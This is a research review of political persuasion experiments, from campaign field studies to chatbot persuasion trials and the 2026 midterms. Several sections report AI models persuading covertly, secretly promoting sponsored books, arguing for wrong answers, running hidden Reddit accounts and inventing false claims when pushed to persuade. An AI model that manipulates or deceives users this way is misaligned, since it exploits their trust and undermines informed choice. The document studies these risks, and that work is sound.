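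These figures also overstate the advertisements' effect, because viewers at home can look away or forget what they saw before they vote. Hewitt and colleagues used an estimate from earlier research that television advertising costs about $200 per net vote gained. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* restates their calculation that, in the lower-level elections of 2020, the effect in a survey was about 100 times the effect in the field.

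### A whole campaign at once

The pollster Mark Mellman compared most field experiments to giving one group a single potato chip and another group none, then looking for a change in their health. One leaflet might have no detectable effect even if hundreds of messages together had a large one.

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, tested a much larger dose of advertising. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely fought states. Acronym withheld the advertisements from a random group of voters. The advertising platforms could identify about 60 per cent of the people Acronym wanted to reach, and these people received an average of 754 advertisements each.

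Among the two million voters in the analysis, the programme changed overall turnout by -0.06 percentage points, effectively zero. It raised turnout by 0.4 points among Biden leaners and lowered it by 0.3 points among Trump leaners, who may have come to think less of Trump or just lost enthusiasm. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced these results from the same data but found larger effects with a different statistical method.

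Aggarwal and colleagues could see who voted but not whom they voted for, so their experiment is a weak test of persuasion. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured actual votes. They assigned online advertisements to randomly chosen precincts, the small districts in which Americans' votes are counted, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. But their advertisements appeared about 1.1 million times, a far smaller dose than Acronym's.

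Much of Acronym's effort failed at the first step, getting people to read or watch its material. Only 1 per cent of its promoted news stories led to a click, and only about half of its videos played for at least two seconds with at least half of the picture visible on the screen. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertisements could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election.

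### Where humans do persuade

Some campaigns have persuaded voters close to a general election by finding people who did not know something that mattered to them. In Oregon in 2008, an organisation that supported abortion rights used a survey to find voters who agreed with it, many of whom did not realise that their Republican senator did not consistently support those rights. It wrote to them about his record, which reduced his support among them by about 4 points. But most voters do not answer surveys, so a campaign could not find many people this way.

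Working America used experiments to find persuadable voters. In North Carolina, its leaflets about an unpopular law that the Republican governor had supported won over black voters but seemed to put white voters off, which the organisation had not expected. It then removed many white voters from its lists. Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that in one state, choosing voters by such experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing them by polls, experience and intuition. That estimate rests on stronger assumptions than a randomised comparison would.

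In deep canvassing, the canvasser listens without judging, asks about the voter's own experience of being treated unfairly, and invites the voter to compare it with the experience of the people under discussion. In a 2016 paper, Broockman and Kalla reported that a conversation of this kind, lasting about ten minutes, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months in an experiment with 501 voters in South Florida. It also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had seen opposing arguments. In their later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, arguments alone had no effect, but conversations that included an exchange of personal stories changed attitudes for at least four months. That effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

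News organisations can hold people's attention for much longer than a canvasser can. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month. The viewers then gave less conservative answers about public health and an incoming Democratic administration. Because the researchers paid them only to watch, the change still counts as persuasion, but few persuaders could afford to pay a whole population to do the same.

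Other people choose to watch a partisan channel as soon as it becomes available. American cable companies introduced Fox News at different times in different towns for reasons that had little to do with local politics, which allowed researchers to compare the towns. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the channel's persuasion rate at 11.6 per cent in the 2000 presidential election. In Russia in 1999, they put the rate for NTV, an independent channel opposed to Vladimir Putin, at 7.7 per cent. Free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* produced a rate of 19.5 per cent for the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia, although that experiment involved only about 1,000 people and relied on what they said about their votes. (For vote shares the calculation is more complicated than the formula above.)

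A high persuasion rate can still produce a small change in the vote if few additional people are exposed. Fox News raised the Republican vote share by only about 0.4 points because its arrival increased the share of people who watched it by less than 4 points. In Russia, exposure to NTV was 47 points higher where people could receive it, and the parties opposed to Putin received 17 per cent of the vote there, compared with 10.7 per cent elsewhere.

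### Better persuaders and persuaders without rivals

Nearly all these experiments measured how human messages affected voters in a competitive democracy, mostly the United States. Their results don't put an upper limit on what a better persuader could do. Kalla and Broockman point out that several ways of encouraging people to vote had little effect until researchers used ideas from psychology to design messages that worked much better. Someone might make a similar discovery about persuasion. Controlled experiments have already compared AI conversations with ordinary political advertisements.

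A better persuader would still need people's attention. Most people stopped watching Acronym's videos near the beginning, so improving the endings could not have rescued its campaign. An AI assistant that people already consult would have less difficulty getting their attention, and its owner could attempt something like deep canvassing without training and paying thousands of canvassers.

The experiments also don't show what a persuader could achieve without rivals. Kalla and Broockman attribute the failure of late campaigning to party labels and to the arguments voters have already heard from both sides. A government that bans other parties and controls the news removes much of both, so its messages might work more like those in a primary, or like early messages that nobody ever answers. But its subjects can compare what it tells them with their own experience of its rule, and accepting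 a ruler's right to be obeyed is a much bigger commitment than choosing between two candidates for mayor.

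## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI

A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once and follow different instructions in each, so researchers can compare ways of persuading far more cheaply than with human canvassers. In the largest project of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on 707 British political issues.

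British adults held more than 91,000 text conversations with AI models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, before and after each conversation. A model's effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

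### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. On that trend, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the leading models of early 2025 would shift people's views about 3 points more than those models did.

Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior, made a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also did their own post-training, in which they trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Theorists expect a very capable persuader to search for what works, and this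 is a simple form of that search. The method added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available models, and raised the smaller of them from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. Among commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points. The method therefore helped weaker persuaders more than strong ones, and an actor without access to the largest models could use it.

The instructions in a model's prompt also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some more psychological approaches did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing, which has changed attitudes for months when human canvassers do it on doorsteps. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such methods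 may work less well when the listener senses no real empathy.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1. This counts against the argument that an AI could persuade a whole population by choosing the right appeal for each person. However, the models had at most each person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that someone had used for years, as Amodei imagines, would have much more information. The comparison also measured only the effect of adding information about the person, since a chatbot adapts to each reply even without it.

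Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best model, prompt, post-training and personalisation together had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

Conversation seemed to make the AI more persuasive. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly better than one generic message. According to *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026), the study compared four methods on nearly 3,700 Americans: a single paragraph, a paragraph tailored to the reader, a six-turn debate, and an interview that invited people to persuade themselves. Opinions moved by roughly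 2.5 to 4 points whichever method the AI used.

A difference in design may explain the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core facts and arguments were the same in all four conditions, whereas a chatbot in the British experiments could add new material with every reply. Conversation may increase persuasion mainly by letting the chatbot present more arguments.

### Elections in three countries

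Presidential candidates are a harder test of persuasion than policies because voters have usually heard a lot about them. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side or the other in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports a larger shift among Harris voters, who moved almost 4 points, than among Trump voters, who moved 2.3. It also reports that a chatbot supporting the candidate someone already preferred had little effect.

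In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters moved by about 10 points, much further than in the United States. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports Rand's estimate that about one in ten respondents in those two countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

Even the American effect was several times that of a typical campaign advertisement, but most of it may not have changed any votes. A referee noted in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that a voter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed their view very little.

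The pattern resembles that in field experiments with human campaigners, who persuade people more easily about ballot measures than about famous candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shifts reached double figures in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Chatbots were also more persuasive when discussing a candidate's policies than the candidate's personality, and much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

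According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Perfectly rational listeners would discount its arguments, and on average would not move towards whichever side it took. Opponents of each candidate did move towards the AI's side, which suggests that people don't fully allow for an advocate's choice of facts. The limit on persuasion that economists have derived for rational receivers may therefore be too strict for real people.

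### AI against expert humans

None of this establishes that AI persuades better than a skilled person would in the same conversation. Early systems were no more persuasive than human communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with nearly 54,000 people, which found that AI and humans had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people intended to do.

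*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far, four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three, people rated one of ten British policy proposals, talked by text with either a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

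The researchers worked to find and motivate good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals they thought they could argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

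| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than people on all ten proposals. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person.

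Individual humans within each group hardly differed in persuasiveness, and the elite debaters did only about 1 point better than members of the public who had won an online tournament. This fits the theory that persuasion has a low skill ceiling for people. AI exceeded that ceiling, averaging 13.9 points in the first two experiments, while the best individual human estimate was 9.9, for a coached debater.

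In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

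The AI normally replied in less than a second with 294 words, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then made the AI wait about as long and write about as little as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from -1.7 to 1.6.

Whether AI is a superhuman persuader therefore depends partly on whether a fair comparison should hold speed equal. That question doesn't matter to someone who wants to persuade people by text, because an AI outside the experiment will not slow itself down. But the result suggests that the AI had no insight into people that a champion debater lacked. It also leaves open how well humans would do with better tools. The experiment prevented the debaters from pasting text, whereas a campaign could give its staff a library of prepared answers to paste.

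An AI should lose some of its advantage in speech, because people speak much faster than they type and the AI has to talk at a pace listeners can follow. The available experiment on AI telephone calls tested the effect of the voice's gender instead. *The Sound of Persuasion* put 4,300 people on the telephone with lifelike AI agents that had the same prompt but either a male or a female voice. The two voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices did worse when they took positions at odds with stereotypes about women. Persuasion evidently depends on who seems to be speaking as well as on the argument, although an AI can choose its voice.

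### The volume of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how much information it supplied. They counted fact-checkable claims, of which the AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, human and AI alike, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between human and AI persuaders.

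Participants' ratings support the same conclusion. Those who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, each by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt less understood, but only by about 7 points.

It is still unclear why making more claims would persuade people better. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. Different people may also respond to different arguments, so a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to include the right one. If so, making many claims would achieve much of what theorists expected from personalisation, because a chatbot that covers every argument does not need to know in advance which one will succeed.

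This mechanism also implies a limit. The relation was roughly logarithmic, so each tripling of the number of claims added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. Another 4 would take more than 100 claims, or over 5,000 words at the AI's usual length per claim, which few people could read in a 14-minute conversation. Large further gains would have to come from better arguments, longer acquaintance or something else that these experiments did not test.

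*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that asking chatbots for more facts does not always make them more persuasive. Its two experiments, with 19,145 participants, tested arguments about raising the American minimum wage and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. In the second experiment, the chatbots argued against whatever position the person already held. The figures below are changes in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, averaged over both issues and both directions.

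| Model | Simple instruction to persuade | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The averages are imprecise because effects varied between issues, but the drop for GPT-5 is large, and GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment. With the simple instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by contacting their state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these calls to action, but not in conversations that cited more sources and numbers. Neither pattern establishes a cause, since a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

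Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was in a conversation and did not count claims, so their results don't directly contradict the claim-count explanation. The results do show that telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave that instruction to every model in their policy experiments, so some of those models might have beaten the debaters by more with a simpler instruction.

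The same project also compared AI directly with campaign advertising. On immigration, a video of an advocate, lasting up to a minute, raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots' lead is substantial, but the video's effect is far larger than any that advertisements have achieved for presidential candidates. The topic can therefore matter more than whether a person or an AI does the persuading.

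### Persuasion and accuracy

Models pushed to supply more facts also supply more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. The newer version of GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 per cent with other prompts to 62 per cent with the prompt that asked for information. In the combination designed for maximum persuasion, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. Rand suspects that models run out of true claims and start making up false ones.

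The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the later experiments against human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought they had heard lies.

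That counts against a strong version of Mercier's view that people vet what others tell them. But the false claims may have been plausible, and a statistic about British policy is hard to check in the middle of a conversation. Someone with a weak case can evidently still persuade listeners of things the listeners cannot check.

### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measured only people's stated opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. If that holds generally, such conversations are a poor way to get people to act, even though they are effective at changing opinions.

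Their fourth experiment therefore used a different prompt, instructing the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. It tested the AI against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI increased both the number of people who gave and the amount donors gave.

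The money was real, but the amount was very small, and participants had received it only for taking part. The experiment shows that AI can beat professionals at getting people to do something small, easy and socially approved. It provides little evidence about acts that require sacrifice, and because the AI followed a different prompt, the experiment doesn't show that people who change their opinion about a policy then act on it.

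### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the American election experiment.

The comparison with expert humans had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero). AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. When people in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

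Some of the effect survived, which is evidence that the original changes were partly genuine, since people who had only tried to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer ten months later. But only about a seventh of the effect of a single conversation remained. A single conversation might still be enough for a persuader who needs a decision the same day, such as a vote or a surrender. A persuader who needs people to accept a government for years would have to keep talking to them, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect, only restore what had faded, or become tiresome.

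### What paid volunteers cannot show about rule or war

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. This ensured that they encountered the persuasive message, whereas much of the human campaigning in field experiments failed because it didn't reach people. Rand thinks it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot at all. Those who would refuse may also be harder to persuade, and in a country with an unpopular ruler they probably include many of the people the ruler most needs to win over.

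Paying people for their attention also hides how they feel about being approached by an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion leaves aside whether people regard such outreach as legitimate. This omission is serious for a ruler, because citizens who learned that the state had assigned each of them an AI to persuade them to be loyal might come to agree with the state about taxes and still think less of its right to govern.

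The topics were also mostly ones on which people can change their minds without consequences. People seem to move less where their loyalties are stronger. AI shifted opinion by about 13 points on British policies, about 10 on Canadian and Polish elections, and less than 4 on Harris and Trump, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and questions. No participant was asked to give up a commitment to a nation or a religion, and none faced prison, the loss of friends or death for changing sides.

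The persuaders and their listeners were also strangers, so the results may not apply where listeners already trust or distrust the persuader. A doctor or an old friend might do better than the debaters did, and an enemy would probably do worse. Someone who hears from a researcher's chatbot that Britain should change a policy has no particular reason to suspect a trap, but a soldier who receives a message from the army besieging him knows why it wants him to believe it.

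## AI persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to hear an argument, but most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. Someone who controlled the chatbot could wait for a suitable subject to come up and then slip in an argument. Kalla (2026) tested this approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

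### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla randomly assigned the experiment's 3,160 participants to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot built to argue covertly against each user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Kalla registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose which results to report after seeing them.

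Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, or about 4 points on a yes-or-no question, although adjusting for people's initial views would reduce that margin. The covert effect could therefore easily be zero. It could also be a few times larger than the estimate, but even 0.12 standard deviations would be a third of the effect of one open conversation.

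The average effect may have been small because the chatbot seldom made its case, since people who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails give it few chances to discuss economic policy, or because it argued often and failed to persuade. If it seldom got the chance, covert persuasion might work better on a subject that people ask about constantly, such as a war their country is fighting. The experiment covered only one policy, and eight weeks is a short time to come to rely on an unfamiliar chatbot. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of covert arguments from earlier weeks.

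Concealment probably helps a persuader once a conversation has begun. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 people in Britain. Telling them that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. A label identifying the text only as AI-generated, modelled on the European Union's design, made no meaningful difference. Even so, Kalla's covert chatbot did far worse than the open one, which had the user's full attention for a whole conversation on the subject.

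### Texts and advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns can't pay voters to talk to them, so in the American midterm elections of November 2026, some tried to start conversations by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Campaigns give the chatbots approved material to work from, and a single chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some chatbots only record what voters care about, while others also try to change voters' minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person nearly always writes and sends the opening message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

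Few voters reply when a campaign's AI assistant texts them. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters whom the group had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 responded, or roughly 1 per cent. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied.

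Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave NPR a more flattering figure of 5 to 10 per cent. But it also said that 2.5 million messages had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. Both statements could be true if the company texted the same people several times or counted only longer exchanges as conversations.

Only 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply exchange ten or more messages, according to Vector Political. Tadepalli gives the same range for people who stay engaged for an hour or more, although they may exchange only a few texts in that time. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. AI could make this overuse worse, because campaigns that can hold more conversations at little extra cost have a reason to send more opening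 messages.

Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Tadepalli points out that Republicans did about 90 per cent of this spending and lost badly, and that polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have done better than their polls if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign.

Election results cannot isolate the effect of messages in this way. Suppose that AI advertisements gained Republicans one point, while unexpectedly high Democratic turnout and polling errors together shifted the result five points toward Democrats relative to the polls. The polls would still have missed by four points, and Republicans would have lost by more without the advertisements. For the same reason, Taylor's easy win in Wisconsin after her supporters used a chatbot does not show that chatbots win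 elections. The midterms do make a very large effect unlikely, since something equally large would have had to cancel it.

The advertisements are also a poor test of what the laboratory experiments measured. AI made them, but voters watched them like any other advertisement and could not reply. Making a video with AI reduces its cost but does not necessarily make it more persuasive. A campaign could test whether its chatbot worked by withholding it from a random part of its list, as Acronym did with its advertisements in 2020.

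### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments and their agents face fewer legal and ethical limits than election campaigns. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on covert operations that used ChatGPT. The first report described five operations. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else replied.

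The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the United States should let the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli is unimpressed by these too and doubts that the posts changed anyone's mind, but that impression is not based on a measurement.

AI-generated disinformation may reach a large audience without being believed. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 false or misleading items known or suspected to have been made or altered by AI, which had been viewed tens of millions of times in total. It rated 66 of them as having little or no potential to cause harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim and in 19 because the subject was unimportant. It rated the other 46 as having substantial potential for harm, which included contributing to unrest and changing political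 attitudes.

These were judgements about what the items could do, since nobody measured how many people changed their views. The sample was also unrepresentative, because it came from Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, and fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate. Full Fact was certain of AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases.

OpenAI can report only on operations that use its products and that it detects, and these may also be the less competent ones. An intelligence service could instead run a freely available model on its own computers and give it the kind of extra training in persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

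Covert persuaders can also seek out people who already want to argue. Researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to dispute them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the accounts' persuasive tactics after an ethical backlash had ended the experiment. The forum gave the accounts an attentive but unusual audience, since most people don't ask strangers to change their minds.

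How easily successful persuasion could stay hidden depends on its purpose. An operation that shifted a national election would probably have to reach millions of people, some of whom would likely notice something odd. Private messages to fifty army officers might leave no public trace. The absence of visible successes is therefore some evidence against covert mass persuasion, but almost none against small operations aimed at chosen individuals.

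### Attention as the bottleneck

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Tadepalli and Simon, 2026) gives the same explanation for the gap between the experiments and politics. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to win people's attention first. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. Getting attention is difficult, and changing a view someone already holds is even harder.

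The response rates to campaign texts support the point about attention. So does a figure in 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a news feature in the journal *Science*. The article reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. That is about 0.9 per cent, close to the response rate in Wisconsin.

Attention also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI conversations are very cheap, but the saving is only a quarter to a half, presumably because campaigns must still pay to find people who will talk. At those prices, the $187 million that campaigns spent on AI advertisements would have paid to persuade 2.5 to 3.9 million voters. But a campaign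 would soon run out of willing listeners, and each additional voter would then cost more.

A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters and 1.7 per cent reply. If a fifth of those 17,000 people stay engaged, 3,400 have a real conversation. If the conversations work as well as the open one in Kalla's experiment, about 700 people change sides. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert humans, about 15 per cent of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, about 100 of the 700 would still hold their new view. If a million people instead regularly used an assistant that covertly argued for the same position, a one-percentage-point effect would move 10,000 of them.

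| | Campaign chatbot by text | Widely used assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People it can argue with | 3,400 | All, but only when the topic arises |
| Effect on a yes-or-no question | 21 points | 1 point |
| People who change sides | About 700 | 10,000 |
| Still changed after five to ten months | About 100 | About 1,500 if the arguments stop and the effect fades at the same rate |

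Both calculations assume that everyone initially disagrees with the persuader, since Kalla's covert chatbot always argued against the user's existing view. If half of the people already agreed, the numbers would halve.

The calculation for the text campaign also assumes that:

- voters who reply to a text are as easy to persuade as participants in an experiment;
- a fifth of them stay engaged, which is the top of the reported range (at a tenth, about 50 people would remain persuaded);
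- voters who drop out early do not change their minds at all;
- no rival answers the chatbot's arguments;
- the subject is as easy to change minds about as an economic policy, which is unlikely for a famous candidate;
- a rate of fading that researchers measured on a 100-point scale also applies to people who switch sides.

After only one month, more of the effect should remain. At the one-month persistence rates from Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments, about 260 to 300 of the 700 would still hold the new view.

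None of these numbers measures votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI increased the number of people who signed real British petitions, but the effects on people's attitudes did not correspond to the effects on their actions.

The calculation for the assistant assumes that ordinary users resemble Kalla's participants, use the assistant about as much and raise the subject about as often. It also assumes that the one-point estimate is accurate. Given the rough margin of error stated earlier, the number who change sides could be between zero and about 50,000.

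Despite these uncertainties, the text campaign illustrates how little extra persuasive skill can achieve when few people are listening. An AI that convinced everyone it talked to would win over 3,400 of the million voters, about five times as many as before. Getting all million voters to talk to it would multiply the result by nearly 300. The argument from attention is therefore sound for mass campaigns, but much weaker for a persuader who needs to convince only a few people and can spend months arranging to meet each of them.

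The participants in Kalla's experiment had already agreed to use the chatbot, so they did not need to be recruited, but they still had to be persuaded to pay attention to one particular subject.

### What control of an assistant would change

The owner of an AI assistant already has an audience that others can't easily reach, and some of its users bring up politics themselves. Campaigns have noticed this, and NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised them to state their candidates' positions on specific issues clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and party platforms. Chatbots also often cite old YouTube interviews. A campaign that follows this advice might influence the answers, but the assistant's owner could change them directly.

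The owner could also intervene at the moment of choice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, some with the help of an AI that covertly promoted sponsored titles. The promotion changed which books people chose but did not make them noticeably more willing to give up their book for a dollar. People looking for a book often have no firm preference, and they have asked for a recommendation. An undecided voter who asks an assistant about an obscure local candidate is in a similar position, but someone whose brother is a political prisoner already has a firm view of the government.

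An AI's record of helpfulness would give its owner a further advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had assistants argue for incorrect answers to questions. People agreed with them 42 per cent of the time in conversation, but only 17 per cent of the time when the assistants gave a fixed hint. When people in the conversation groups received feedback, they agreed with a wrong answer from a previously helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time, more often than with one from a previously unhelpful assistant. This is some evidence that an owner could use a reputation for honest help to carry out one important deception, a strategy that Kalla's experiment did not test.

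It also did not test the effect of leaving facts out. An assistant that never mentions a massacre doesn't have to persuade anyone about it. This would be closer to controlling the news than to winning a debate, and would work best for a government that also controlled people's other sources of information about the massacre.

An assistant's owner could not make people ask about the subject the owner cares about. The owner could have the assistant raise politics uninvited, but that would make the attempt to persuade easier to notice, and users could switch to a competitor unless a government had banned the alternatives. Users emotionally attached to their chatbot might be slower to leave. Many users could also compare answers with one another, so they would be more likely to discover a slant that reached everybody than a lie told to one official.

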